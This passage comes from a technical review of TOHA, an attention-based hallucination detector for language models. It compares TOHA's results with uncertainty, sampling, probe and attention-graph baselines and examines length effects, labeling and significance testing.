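The balance between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers doesn't favour TOHA, because ROC AUC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. Because of that balance, though, the percentages don't measure how often these models hallucinate.

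The models produced all of these hallucinations while answering normally. Some benchmarks instead use false answers that a model was told to write, which are much easier to spot. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark of this kind, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth questions.

### Short and long responses

A one-word response can leave the response part of the graph with one node and one edge. With no other edges to average over, a single unusual attention weight determines the score. In principle this makes TOHA less reliable on very short answers, but its results on CoQA, where answers are often short, are among its best.

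Long responses cause a different problem, because the hallucinated part may be a small share of the text. Suppose grounded tokens have edges of length 0.4 and hallucinated ones 0.9. If 10 of a response's 200 tokens are hallucinated, the average edge length rises only from 0.4 to 0.425, whereas a short answer that is wrong throughout would average 0.9. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that RAGTruth responses average 194 tokens across all three tasks, so this dilution is probably common there. It would explain why the best heads separate the classes so much less on RAGTruth than on CoQA.

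Length can also make a detector look better than it is. If hallucinated responses tend to be longer, any score that grows with length will seem to detect them. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that EigenScore's correlation with response length was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Mistral-7B. For Mistral, answer length alone gave an average ROC AUC of 0.693 on three question sets, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. These models answered without a supplied text.

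Dividing by the number of response tokens, as TOHA does, may not remove every effect of length. Later tokens can spread their attention over more text, so edges could lengthen as a response goes on, even if everything in it is supported.

Length is more of a concern on CoQA and SQuAD because of the overlap filter. A response with a Rouge-L of 1 is exactly as long as its reference answer, usually a few words, while a hallucinated response can be any length. The SQuAD prompt asked for "a brief but complete sentence", so responses that exactly match a short reference did not follow the instruction. Length alone might therefore separate correct from hallucinated responses quite well.

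Bazarova and colleagues plot the distribution of response lengths but report no baseline that uses only length, so their results can't rule out that length alone predicts which answers are hallucinated. There is some indirect evidence against this. If length were a strong predictor on SQuAD, and EigenScore followed length there as closely as it did in *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore should have done well. But its ROC AUC in the TOHA paper is 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B, about the level of guessing.

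Two papers show how to test for the problem directly. *The First Token Knows* (2026) correlates a confidence score with answer length after removing the effect of correctness from both. The correlation almost disappeared on one question set. On another it was as strong as −0.18 for one model, which the paper lists as a limitation. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts responses into four groups by length and computes the ROC AUC in each. Its detector scored 0.96 to 0.98 in all four groups, but 0.87 on the longest tenth of responses, a set of only 31. Either check would need only the scores, labels and lengths that TOHA's experiments already produced.

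On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues found that every detector they compared by context length did worse on contexts of more than 5,000 characters, with F1 scores 0.09 to 0.23 lower than on short ones. In their tests, ReDeEP, which uses attention maps as TOHA does, could not process 14 to 22 per cent of the responses because the contexts were too long. The longest context among the RAGTruth questions has about 2,800 characters, so TOHA's results on them are little evidence of how it would perform on long documents.

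## Comparison with uncertainty and repeated sampling

Bazarova and colleagues compared TOHA with eight detectors, five of which measure how unsure a model is of its answer. Perplexity and maximum entropy do this using token probabilities, while SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore sample extra answers. TOHA outperforms most of the five when the sampling methods use only one to five extra answers. With 20, SelfCheckGPT performs nearly as well as TOHA.

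### How the five scores work

Suppose the library's assistant writes "It closes at 4", and each word is one token. The model gave the first three words a probability of 0.9 each and "4" a probability of 0.2. The perplexity of the answer is

$$(0.9^3 \times 0.2)^{-1/4} \approx 1.62$$

If "4" also had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11. A 20-word answer that contains the same doubtful word, and whose other words all have a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of only 1.20. Perplexity is an average, so one wrong detail barely raises it in a long response.

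Maximum entropy avoids this by computing the entropy at every position and keeping only the highest value. A position where two words are equally likely has an entropy of 0.69, however long the response is. But the two words could be "closes" and "shuts", in which case the entropy reflects only a choice of wording. A long response also has more positions where a high value can occur.

SelfCheckGPT has several versions. Bazarova and colleagues used the one based on natural language inference (NLI), in which a separate classifier estimates the probability that one text contradicts another. With sampled answers $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, the score of a sentence $s$ is

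$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r_k, s)$$

Suppose the library closes at 2 according to four of five sampled answers and at 4 according to the fifth. If the classifier gives contradiction probabilities of 0.95 for the four and 0.05 for the fifth, "It closes at 4" scores 0.77, the mean of the five probabilities.

Semantic entropy sorts the same five answers into a group of four and a group of one. Its value is $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if no two did. The score applies to the question rather than to an individual answer, so "It closes at 2" and "It closes at 4" would both get 0.50. Agnimo and colleagues distinguish such query-level scores from scores for a particular response, such as perplexity.

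If semantic entropy is calculated only from the number of answers in each group, five samples allow just seven different scores, so many responses will tie. The standard version also weights the answers by their probabilities, which breaks most of the ties.

For EigenScore, Bazarova and colleagues represented each sampled answer by the vector of its last token in layer 16. The determinant in the score is the product of the variances along the main directions in which these vectors vary, so the score is lower when the answers' vectors are more alike. In two dimensions, for example, variances of 2 and 0.5 give a log-determinant of 0, while variances of 0.2 and 0.05 give −4.6.

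### Confident and still unfaithful

None of these scores compares the answer with the document. A model's probability for the next word depends on both the prompt and what the model learned in training. Suppose the library's notice leaves out Saturday hours, and the training data described many libraries that close at 5. The model may generate "It closes at 5" with high probability and repeat it in every sample. All five scores would be low, although nothing in the notice supports the answer.

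Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested how much perplexity depends on the evidence in the prompt. They first compared faithful answers with answers to which a model had added one unsupported detail, such as a wrong date, matching the two classes by length. Perplexity separated them with a ROC AUC of 0.81 to 0.91 across four models and two question sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD. This design favours perplexity because a model instructed to insert a detail often inserts one it would be unlikely to write when answering normally.

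The models then answered freely from a single retrieved passage. The ROC AUC of perplexity fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, so unsupported answers tended to be more probable than supported ones. With a second passage, both figures rose to about 0.75.

These two cases were the most prone to reversal, and the Qwen figure is based on only seven supported answers out of 100. Even so, the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.40, which is below chance. The labels are a bigger concern, because some answers labelled "unsupported" were refusals that repeated names from the question, and many readers would not call those hallucinations. On human-labelled RAGTruth questions, perplexity scored 0.58 on average.

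*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also reports that models can hallucinate with high certainty, even when they can answer correctly. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty often reveals hallucinations caused by missing knowledge, randomness or unfaithful generation, but rarely those caused by the model's wrong beliefs. Ansari and Agrahari's results suggest that unfaithful generation can be detected this way only when the prompt contains enough evidence.

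Retrieved text can also lower uncertainty when it shouldn't. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) includes cases where the retrieved text made the answer worse. Uncertainty should have risen in these cases, but semantic entropy fell in all nine settings.

If copying explains TOHA's signal, the method should have an advantage in such cases, because a model that answers from memory has no passage to copy. Bazarova and colleagues did not vary how much evidence the prompt contained, so this remains a prediction.

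### Results with few samples

In their main comparison, Bazarova and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT one extra answer, and semantic entropy and EigenScore five each, to keep the cost closer to TOHA's. The table shows selected ROC AUC values alongside the best of the five baselines in each case:

| Model | Dataset | TOHA | Best of the five baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.68 (maximum entropy) |
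| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 0.90 | 0.76 (semantic entropy) |
| Llama-2-13B | HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.70 (semantic entropy) |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.70 (SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy) |
| Llama-2-7B | MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.65 (maximum entropy) |
| Mistral-7B | XSum | 0.66 | 0.71 (maximum entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoQA | 0.79 | 0.85 (maximum entropy) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoQA | 0.84 | 0.91 (SelfCheckGPT) |

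Excluding HotpotQA, the experiments cover 21 combinations of model and dataset. TOHA beats the best of the five baselines in 12 of them, ties in three and trails in six. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which baseline will be best.

Among the methods that need little compute, maximum entropy is the strongest alternative to TOHA. It beats TOHA in three of the 21 combinations and ties in three, and it requires no labels or extra sampled answers. Perplexity does much worse on Mistral's MS MARCO responses, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.68 for maximum entropy. Part of this gap is probably due to the length of these responses, since perplexity averages over all tokens and so dilutes the effect of a few uncertain ones.

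The paper overstates TOHA's lead on CoQA for Llama-2-7B. It reports an improvement of 21.6 per cent, which matches the relative gain over perplexity, whose ROC AUC is 0.74. The best baseline is semantic entropy at 0.76, and TOHA's gain over it is 0.14, or 18 per cent in relative terms.

The paper also reports TOHA's scores inconsistently. An ablation table swaps the model names on the Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B results for MS MARCO and CoQA. If the ablation table has the names right, TOHA's lead on MS MARCO is on Llama-2-7B, and TOHA trails maximum entropy on Mistral-7B by 0.03.

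On HotpotQA, TOHA's lead is substantial for Llama-2-13B. For Mistral-7B it is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs, so the result is effectively a tie. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) reports 0.78 for Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, using a trained classifier that measures how concentrated each head's attention is. The paper compares this with TOHA's published 0.71, but the two scores don't show which method is better, because van Dijk used a later version of Mistral-7B and labeled answers by matching them to reference strings.

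### SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples

One extra answer is very little for SelfCheckGPT, which originally used 20. When Bazarova and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20, TOHA led SelfCheckGPT in 13 of the 21 combinations, tied in one and trailed in seven. Its average lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.02.

The results for the two newest models are:

| Model | Dataset | TOHA | SelfCheckGPT, 1 sample | SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples |
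|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoQA | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSum | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoQA | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSum | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

TOHA leads in only two of these six. Better models may give more consistent answers when they are right, which would make disagreement between samples a clearer sign of hallucination. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and neither has results on the human-labelled RAGTruth data.

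The evidence that TOHA detects hallucinations better than SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples comes almost entirely from CoQA and SQuAD. The differences between the two methods add up to 0.51 across the 21 combinations, and these two datasets contribute 0.50 of that. Their labels passed through the word-overlap filter, which probably favours a detector that measures copying. On the two RAGTruth parts, TOHA is ahead by 0.02 on average, and on XSum it is behind by 0.02.

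TOHA has a clearer lead over the other two sampling methods. With 20 samples, semantic entropy and EigenScore each beat it only once, on Qwen2.5-7B's CoQA answers. EigenScore's SQuAD and XSum entries for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B look suspicious because they are identical, including their standard deviations. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### What the significance test covers

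Bazarova and colleagues report that TOHA is significantly better than all eight baselines, with a mean rank of 1.67 among the nine methods. They compared each pair of methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods from smallest to largest, ignoring their sign, and then compares the total rank of one method's wins with that of its losses. For TOHA against SelfCheckGPT, the p-value was 0.0016, which is the probability of a result at least this uneven if neither method were better.

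This test used the results with few samples. On the published 20-sample scores, the same test gives rank sums of 146 for TOHA's wins and 64 for its losses, with a p-value of about 0.13. These scores are therefore consistent with no difference between TOHA and SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples.

The test also treats the 21 combinations as independent, but they come from five models and five datasets. If something about CoQA suits TOHA, it will help with all five models and count as five wins. Treating each dataset as one observation would be too strict, but it shows how much the independence assumption matters, because even five wins out of five would then give a p-value of 0.06.

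### Newer uncertainty methods

More recent uncertainty methods have tried to improve on the baselines in the TOHA paper, some by reading attention heads as TOHA does.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, introduced RAUQ, which combines token probabilities with attention. They noticed that in a few heads, each new token normally attends strongly to the preceding token, and that this attention drops when the model writes something false. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "falcon" instead of gloves and a dagger when asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, and one head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at that word.

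RAUQ needs no labels to choose its heads. In each layer, it takes the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token in the response at hand. It then computes a confidence for each token:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_{i,i-1}$ is its attention weight on the preceding token, and $c_{i-1}$ is the preceding token's confidence. The first token's confidence is its probability. RAUQ averages $-\log c_i$ over the response for each middle layer and takes the highest average.

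With $\alpha = 1$, RAUQ ignores attention and ranks responses exactly as perplexity does. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for models without instruction tuning, attention has a large effect. For example, if a token with probability 0.9 follows a token with confidence 0.9, its own confidence is 0.76 when its attention weight on the earlier token is 0.8, but only 0.25 when that weight is 0.1. For instruction-tuned models, the kind TOHA was tested on, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a measure based on entropy, so attention has much less influence.

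RAUQ and TOHA may partly measure the same thing. In TOHA's graph, a response token can attach to the prompt through the token before it, so a drop in attention between the two tokens can also lengthen the forest. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) also found that attention to the preceding token correlates with hallucination in a small number of heads, positively in some and negatively in others.

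Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on 12 datasets and report that it beats earlier uncertainty methods on average. They mainly measured how much the remaining answers improve when a system discards the most uncertain ones, so their results are hard to compare with TOHA's. They also mostly judged answers by similarity to a reference answer, which measures correctness more than support from a supplied text.

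RAUQ does less well in *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Sberbank's detection library. On Qwen3-4B's answers to SQuAD 2.0 questions, RAUQ had a ROC AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.67 for the plain average of token entropy. Focus, an earlier method that uses attention to pass uncertainty from one token to the next, scored 0.64, and a combination of the best uncertainty scores reached 0.69. The paper gives no result for TOHA, although four of its authors also worked on TOHA and the library can compute topological features.

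Weak results have come from more than one group's implementation. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores, including on RAGTruth responses from Mistral-7B and the two Llama-2 models, and found that the scores' link with hallucination was often weak and varied widely between tasks and models.

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a separate model to estimate how well the retrieved text supports the answer, and weights its uncertainty scores accordingly. It aims to find false statements, including those that faithfully repeat an error in the retrieved text. TOHA would classify such statements as grounded.

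### Running time and access

Bazarova and colleagues timed the detectors on 16 MS MARCO examples with Mistral-7B. TOHA was nearly as fast as entropy and about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT when SelfCheckGPT sampled one extra answer. Since SelfCheckGPT typically samples 10 to 20, they conclude that TOHA is over 70 times faster in practice.

The 70-fold figure is a calculation, not a measurement. It is the product of seven and ten, which assumes that every further answer takes as long as the first. Generating the answers in parallel and processing the prompt only once would narrow the gap.

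Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the total time to generate and check an answer. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.16 seconds per answer without a detector, 1.17 seconds with RAUQ and 6.40 seconds with semantic entropy. With the sampling that semantic entropy requires, the whole process took about five and a half times as long, which is still a large delay for a system that has to check every response.

The methods also differ in what they require from the model:

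| Method | Extra answers in the TOHA tests | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | probabilities of the written tokens |
| Maximum entropy | none | probabilities over the whole vocabulary |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1 or 20 | text only, plus an NLI classifier |
| Semantic entropy | 5 or 20 | text, plus token probabilities in the standard version |
| EigenScore | 5 or 20 | internal vectors |
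| TOHA | none | attention weights, plus 50 to 100 labelled responses |

TOHA suits people who run an open model themselves. SelfCheckGPT works with any model that can answer the same question more than once. Methods that use token probabilities need more access to the model than SelfCheckGPT but less than TOHA, and Ansari and Agrahari note that some commercial services may not provide these probabilities.

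Even with an open model, the attention weights may not be readily available. SIRIN reads internal signals through Transformers, a general-purpose library, and uses the faster vLLM server only for generating text and computing token probabilities. Attention code can save memory by processing the attention map in blocks and passing on only the weighted averages, without keeping the whole map. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, one map has a million entries, and all 1,024 maps of Llama-2-7B would take about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. TOHA needs all the maps when it chooses its heads, but at most ten afterwards.

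Agnimo and colleagues recovered the token probabilities of stored RAGTruth responses by running each model over the prompt and the finished response together. The same pass can produce attention maps, so a company that has the model's weights could generate answers with fast software and compute TOHA's score in a second pass.

When only text is available, an alternative to repeated sampling is to have a language model judge the response. Parchiev and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini the source and the response and used the probability of its verdict as a score. Without training on the task, it reached a ROC AUC of 0.89 on RAGTruth questions and 0.82 on summaries. TOHA scored 0.65 to 0.76 on the questions and 0.56 to 0.60 on the summaries. The two papers used different selections of responses, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is much larger than most of the differences between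 TOHA and its uncertainty baselines on the same data.

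## Comparison with trained probes and other attention features

TOHA uses up to 100 hallucination labels, while the five uncertainty scores need none, so a fairer comparison is with a detector that learns from the same labels. The usual choice is a linear probe, which uses a model's hidden vectors instead of its attention maps.

### How a linear probe works

In Llama-2-13B, each token's hidden vector has 5,120 numbers at every layer. A linear probe takes one of these vectors, $h$, or an average over several tokens, and computes

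$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of 5,120 learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the response is hallucinated. In a two-dimensional example, if $h = (1.2, -0.5)$, $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1$, then $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.71.

Training uses labelled responses and the hidden vectors that the model computes for them. It adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise a penalty of $-\log p$ for each hallucinated response and $-\log(1-p)$ for each grounded one. Most versions also penalise large weights so that the probe relies less on chance patterns.

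Whoever builds the probe also has to choose which layer and token to use, and this choice can matter a lot. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, trained probes to find the hallucinated tokens in Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about supplied documents. The probes' ROC AUC was 0.73 at layer 24 but 0.67 at layer 32.

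Like TOHA, a probe needs access to the model's internals. But hidden vectors are easier to get than attention maps, because the model computes them in full even when it uses memory-saving attention code.

### The same 100 labels

Bazarova and colleagues trained a linear probe on 100 labelled responses, the most that TOHA uses, and compared the two methods on Llama-2-13B:

| Dataset | TOHA | Linear probe |
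|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DM | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| CoQA | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| XSum | 0.66 | 0.58 |

TOHA leads on all five datasets, by 0.10 on average. CoQA accounts for more than half of the combined lead, and its labels passed through the word-overlap filter, which probably favours TOHA. On the two datasets with human labels, MS MARCO and CNN/DM, TOHA leads by 0.05 and 0.01. Each score has a standard error of about 0.035, so these two leads are too small to show a clear difference between the methods.

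The paper doesn't state which layer or token the probe used, so it is hard to tell whether this was a good probe. The probe's scores are close to plain entropy's, which requires no labels. Either the probe used a poor layer, or 100 labels were too few for it to learn much.

The second explanation is plausible for any probe of this size. A probe with 5,120 weights trained on 100 responses can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, so its success on those responses is no evidence that it will work on new ones.

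A simplified model shows how much this can cost. Suppose that the vectors in each class scatter equally in $d$ directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages of the two classes are a distance $\delta$ apart. The probe uses the difference between the averages of $n$ hallucinated and $n$ grounded responses as its weights. Its ROC AUC on new responses is then approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\delta^2 + 2d/n)}}\right)$$

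where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $2d/n$ is the noise from estimating $d$ weights with $n$ responses per class. With $\delta = 2$ and unlimited labels, the ROC AUC is 0.92. With 5,120 directions and 50 responses per class, it is only 0.58, and with 5,000 per class it is 0.87.

This overstates the problem, because real hidden vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions. With 200 directions, 50 responses per class would give 0.79. Still, a probe trained on 100 labels can perform much worse than the same probe trained on more.

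TOHA avoids most of this noise because it fits no weights. But extra labels help it less than they help a probe, which can keep improving, because once the ranking is stable, more labels can't improve a plain average. The comparison therefore supports using TOHA when labels are scarce, at least on this model, but provides little evidence about how the methods compare with thousands of labels. Testing both with 50, 100, 500 and more labels would show where the probe catches up, if it does.

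### Probes with more training data

*OpenHalDet* trains its probes on 60 per cent of each dataset. One of them is SAPLMA, the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Another, PRISM, adds a prompt designed to make the hidden vectors more informative about truthfulness. The table compares their ROC AUC on RAGTruth with that of perplexity and HaloScope, which trains a classifier without hallucination labels:

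| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| PRISM | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| HaloScope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

SAPLMA beats perplexity on all four models, by 0.03 to 0.08. Hidden vectors therefore contain a usable signal on this kind of data, and probes trained with more labels can do better than the weak one in the TOHA paper. But training on labels doesn't guarantee a good detector. PRISM is the best method in this table on one model but scores 0.09 below perplexity on another. ICR Probe, which combines changes in the hidden vectors with attention maps, scores 0.53 to 0.60.

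TOHA is not among the benchmark's 16 detectors. The closest comparison is on XSum with Llama-3.1-8B, where SAPLMA scored 0.67 in the benchmark and TOHA scored 0.65 in its own paper. The responses and labels differ, since the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, but the scores show no sign of a large gap between the two methods on these summaries.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports higher scores on RAGTruth. Its classifiers use the activations of a separate open model that processes the text. The best ROC AUC was between 0.81 and 0.84 for each of seven such models, although the largest had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper compares this with 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP. ReDeEP's scores come from the pooled dataset, where a classifier can do nearly as well just by recognising which examples belong to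 the data task. The new classifiers may also have gained from recognising that task.

Text alone can also reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for this by training a baseline on text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's wording and meaning), without any signal from the model under test. It measures the gap between this baseline and every ROC AUC above 0.85. It also resamples the test responses to get a confidence interval, and shuffles the labels to check that the score falls to about 0.5. On HaluEval and MedHallu, two sets of artificial hallucinations, the text baseline beat one of the detectors that used internal signals.

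The same check would be useful for TOHA's scores of 0.92 on CoQA and 0.88 on SQuAD, where the overlap filter may have made the answers easy to tell apart by their text alone.

### HaloScope and ReDeEP

HaloScope is designed to offer the benefit of a trained probe without labelled data. It collects hidden vectors from many responses and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then uses each response's position along these directions to estimate whether the response is hallucinated, and trains a classifier with these estimates as labels. This works only if hallucination is one of the main reasons the vectors differ. If topic or length matters more, the classifier learns to recognise topic or length instead. HaloScope's scores of 0.57 to 0.61 on RAGTruth in *OpenHalDet* suggest that the assumption often fails on such data, so beating HaloScope is not a demanding test for TOHA.

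ReDeEP (Sun et al., 2025) is closer to TOHA in its aims because it was designed for answers based on retrieved text. It combines two scores. The external context score measures how much the model uses the retrieved text, through attention heads that copy from it. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model draws on what it learned in training, through its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. A response looks hallucinated when the external score is low and the parametric score is high.

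In the library example, "It closes at 5" would be suspicious if no copying head attended strongly to the notice and the feed-forward layers pushed "5" to the top. TOHA could catch only the first sign. If the model attended strongly to "Saturdays" in the notice but took "5" from its training, the feed-forward layers' contribution would give ReDeEP a clue that TOHA lacks.

That extra signal did not give ReDeEP an advantage in the tests by Bazarova and colleagues. In their two comparisons on the full RAGTruth dataset, TOHA scored 0.70 to ReDeEP's 0.68 and 0.80 to ReDeEP's 0.77.

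These leads are small, and the full dataset includes the data task, so TOHA could also gain here by recognising the task. Its lower score is about what the rule that flags only the data task achieved for Llama-2-7B. TOHA can match ReDeEP on ReDeEP's usual test, but comparing them within each task would give better evidence that TOHA detects hallucinations.

### Does topology add anything to simpler attention statistics?

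TOHA's advantage over probes could come from using attention at all, with the topology adding little. Bazarova and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on different features of the attention maps. On Mistral-7B's MS MARCO responses, the ROC AUC was:

| Feature | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| MTop-Div | 0.86 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.77 |
| Entropy | 0.75 |
| Attention to the first token | 0.65 |

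Chance would not easily explain MTop-Div's lead of 0.09 over the best alternative. MTop-Div also scored higher than first-token attention, which suggests that it measures more than strong attention to the start marker, which often accompanies hallucination. If it were only an indirect measure of that attention, the two classifiers should have scored about the same.

On Llama-2-7B's responses to the same questions, though, the classifier using MTop-Div scored 0.75 and the one using Wasserstein distance scored 0.73, which is effectively a tie on a test set of about 240 responses. Whether the topological feature beats simpler ones may depend on the model.

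These classifiers, trained on the divergences, also outperform TOHA. If the main results label the models correctly, TOHA scored 0.76 for Mistral-7B and 0.65 for Llama-2-7B on MS MARCO, and the classifiers score about 0.10 higher in each case. Averaging a few heads, as TOHA does, seems to leave much of the signal unused, and someone with enough labels would get better results by training a classifier on the same features.

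Another simple statistic is the lookback ratio, on which Lookback Lens is based. For response token $i$ and one head, let $P_i$ be the average attention weight on a prompt token and $R_i$ the average weight on an earlier response token. The ratio is

$$\ell_i = \frac{P_i}{P_i + R_i}$$

A low ratio means that the head attends mostly to what the model has just written, which is a sign of hallucination.

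Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the model has written 10, and the next token puts 0.8 of its attention on the prompt and 0.2 on the response. The average attention per token is then $P_i = 0.008$ for the prompt and $R_i = 0.02$ for the response, which gives a lookback ratio of 0.29. The ratio is the same whether the 0.8 falls on a single prompt token or spreads evenly over all 100. In TOHA's graph, the direct edge to the prompt has length 0.2 if the attention falls on one token and 0.992 if it is spread evenly. A copying head concentrates its attention on one token, so the divergence can detect copying where the lookback ratio can't.

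The ratio also depends on the token's position in the response. If the same token came after 50 response tokens instead of 10, with the same split of attention, its ratio would be 0.67. In practice the split changes as a response grows, but the ratio is still hard to compare between short and long answers.

Bazarova and colleagues tested the lookback ratio in place of MTop-Div, keeping TOHA's procedure for choosing and averaging heads. On Llama-2-7B's CoQA responses, the lookback ratio scored 0.76 and MTop-Div scored 0.90. This is a well-designed control because only the feature changes. It doesn't test Lookback Lens as a whole, which trains a logistic classifier on the ratios from every head.

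MTop-Div captures information that overall attention to the prompt misses, probably the strength of individual links. Topology adds information beyond link strength only when a token attaches through a later token.

Suppose a response has two tokens. The largest attention weight that token 1 puts on the prompt is 0.1. Token 2 puts 0.5 on token 1 and 0.45 on a word in the prompt. If each token is attached to the earlier token it attends to most, the edges have lengths 0.9 and 0.5, averaging 0.70. The minimum spanning forest instead attaches token 2 to the prompt and token 1 to token 2, giving edges of lengths 0.55 and 0.5, averaging 0.53.

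None of these comparisons tests whether that difference helps to detect hallucinations.

### A graph neural network on attention

Frasca and colleagues' method, CHARM, learns which features of the attention graph matter instead of fixing one in advance. Each token is a node, and an edge connects it to every earlier token that at least one head gives an attention weight above 0.05. Each edge stores the weights from all heads, and each node stores the token's attention weights on itself and, in one version, the token's hidden vector.

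A graph neural network then updates each token's vector $h_i$ in rounds:

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = \text{up}\left(h_i^{(t)},\ \sum_j \text{msg}\left(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, x_{ij}, p_{ij}\right)\right)$$

The sum runs over the earlier tokens $j$ connected to token $i$. For each one, a small network called msg combines the vectors of both tokens, the attention weights $x_{ij}$ and a marker $p_{ij}$ that shows whether token $j$ belongs to the prompt or the response. A second small network, up, uses the total to compute token $i$'s new vector. An average or a maximum can replace the sum. After the last round, CHARM either scores each token or averages the tokens' vectors and outputs one score for the response.

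Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of message passing can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired. The msg network keeps weights on the prompt separate from weights on the response, the sum adds up each kind, and the up network computes the ratio. The proof assumes that the graph keeps all edges, however weak, and that texts have a maximum length. A similar proof covers the attention score from LLM-Check, which depends only on how strongly tokens attend to themselves.

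This is the basis for the paper's claim that CHARM "provably subsumes" earlier attention heuristics. The proofs don't cover MTop-Div. One round that took a maximum instead of a sum could find each token's strongest link to an earlier token. But information in CHARM passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so token 1 in the example above could not use its link from token 2. Even if CHARM can represent a heuristic, it may not learn it from a limited number of labels.

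Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and its summaries of CNN articles. In both cases the supplied text contained the correct facts. The ROC AUC for finding hallucinated tokens was:

| Method | NQ | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe, layer 24 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 0.72 | 0.74 |
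| CHARM, attention only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CHARM, attention and hidden vectors | 0.72 | 0.71 |

CHARM with attention alone scores highest on both datasets, but it beats the next-best method by only 0.02 on NQ and 0.01 on CNN. This is a modest gain for a method with far more parameters than Lookback Lens.

Adding hidden vectors made CHARM worse here but improved it on two of three tasks without a supplied document. With Mistral-7B, the ROC AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on sentences that test gender bias in resolving pronouns, and from 0.77 to 0.81 on mathematics problems. On the third task, which tests factual knowledge about films, it was 0.80 with or without hidden vectors. Frasca and colleagues suggest that attention carries most of the signal when the answer should come from a supplied text, while hidden vectors can add to it in some other settings. That would favor TOHA, which is meant only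 for supplied texts, but the evidence is limited to two datasets and one model.

Removing the graph to measure its contribution lowered the ROC AUC on CNN from 0.75 to 0.71. But the version without a graph processes only the nodes, so it loses all attention weights between different tokens as well as the connections. The drop therefore can't be attributed to the graph's structure alone.

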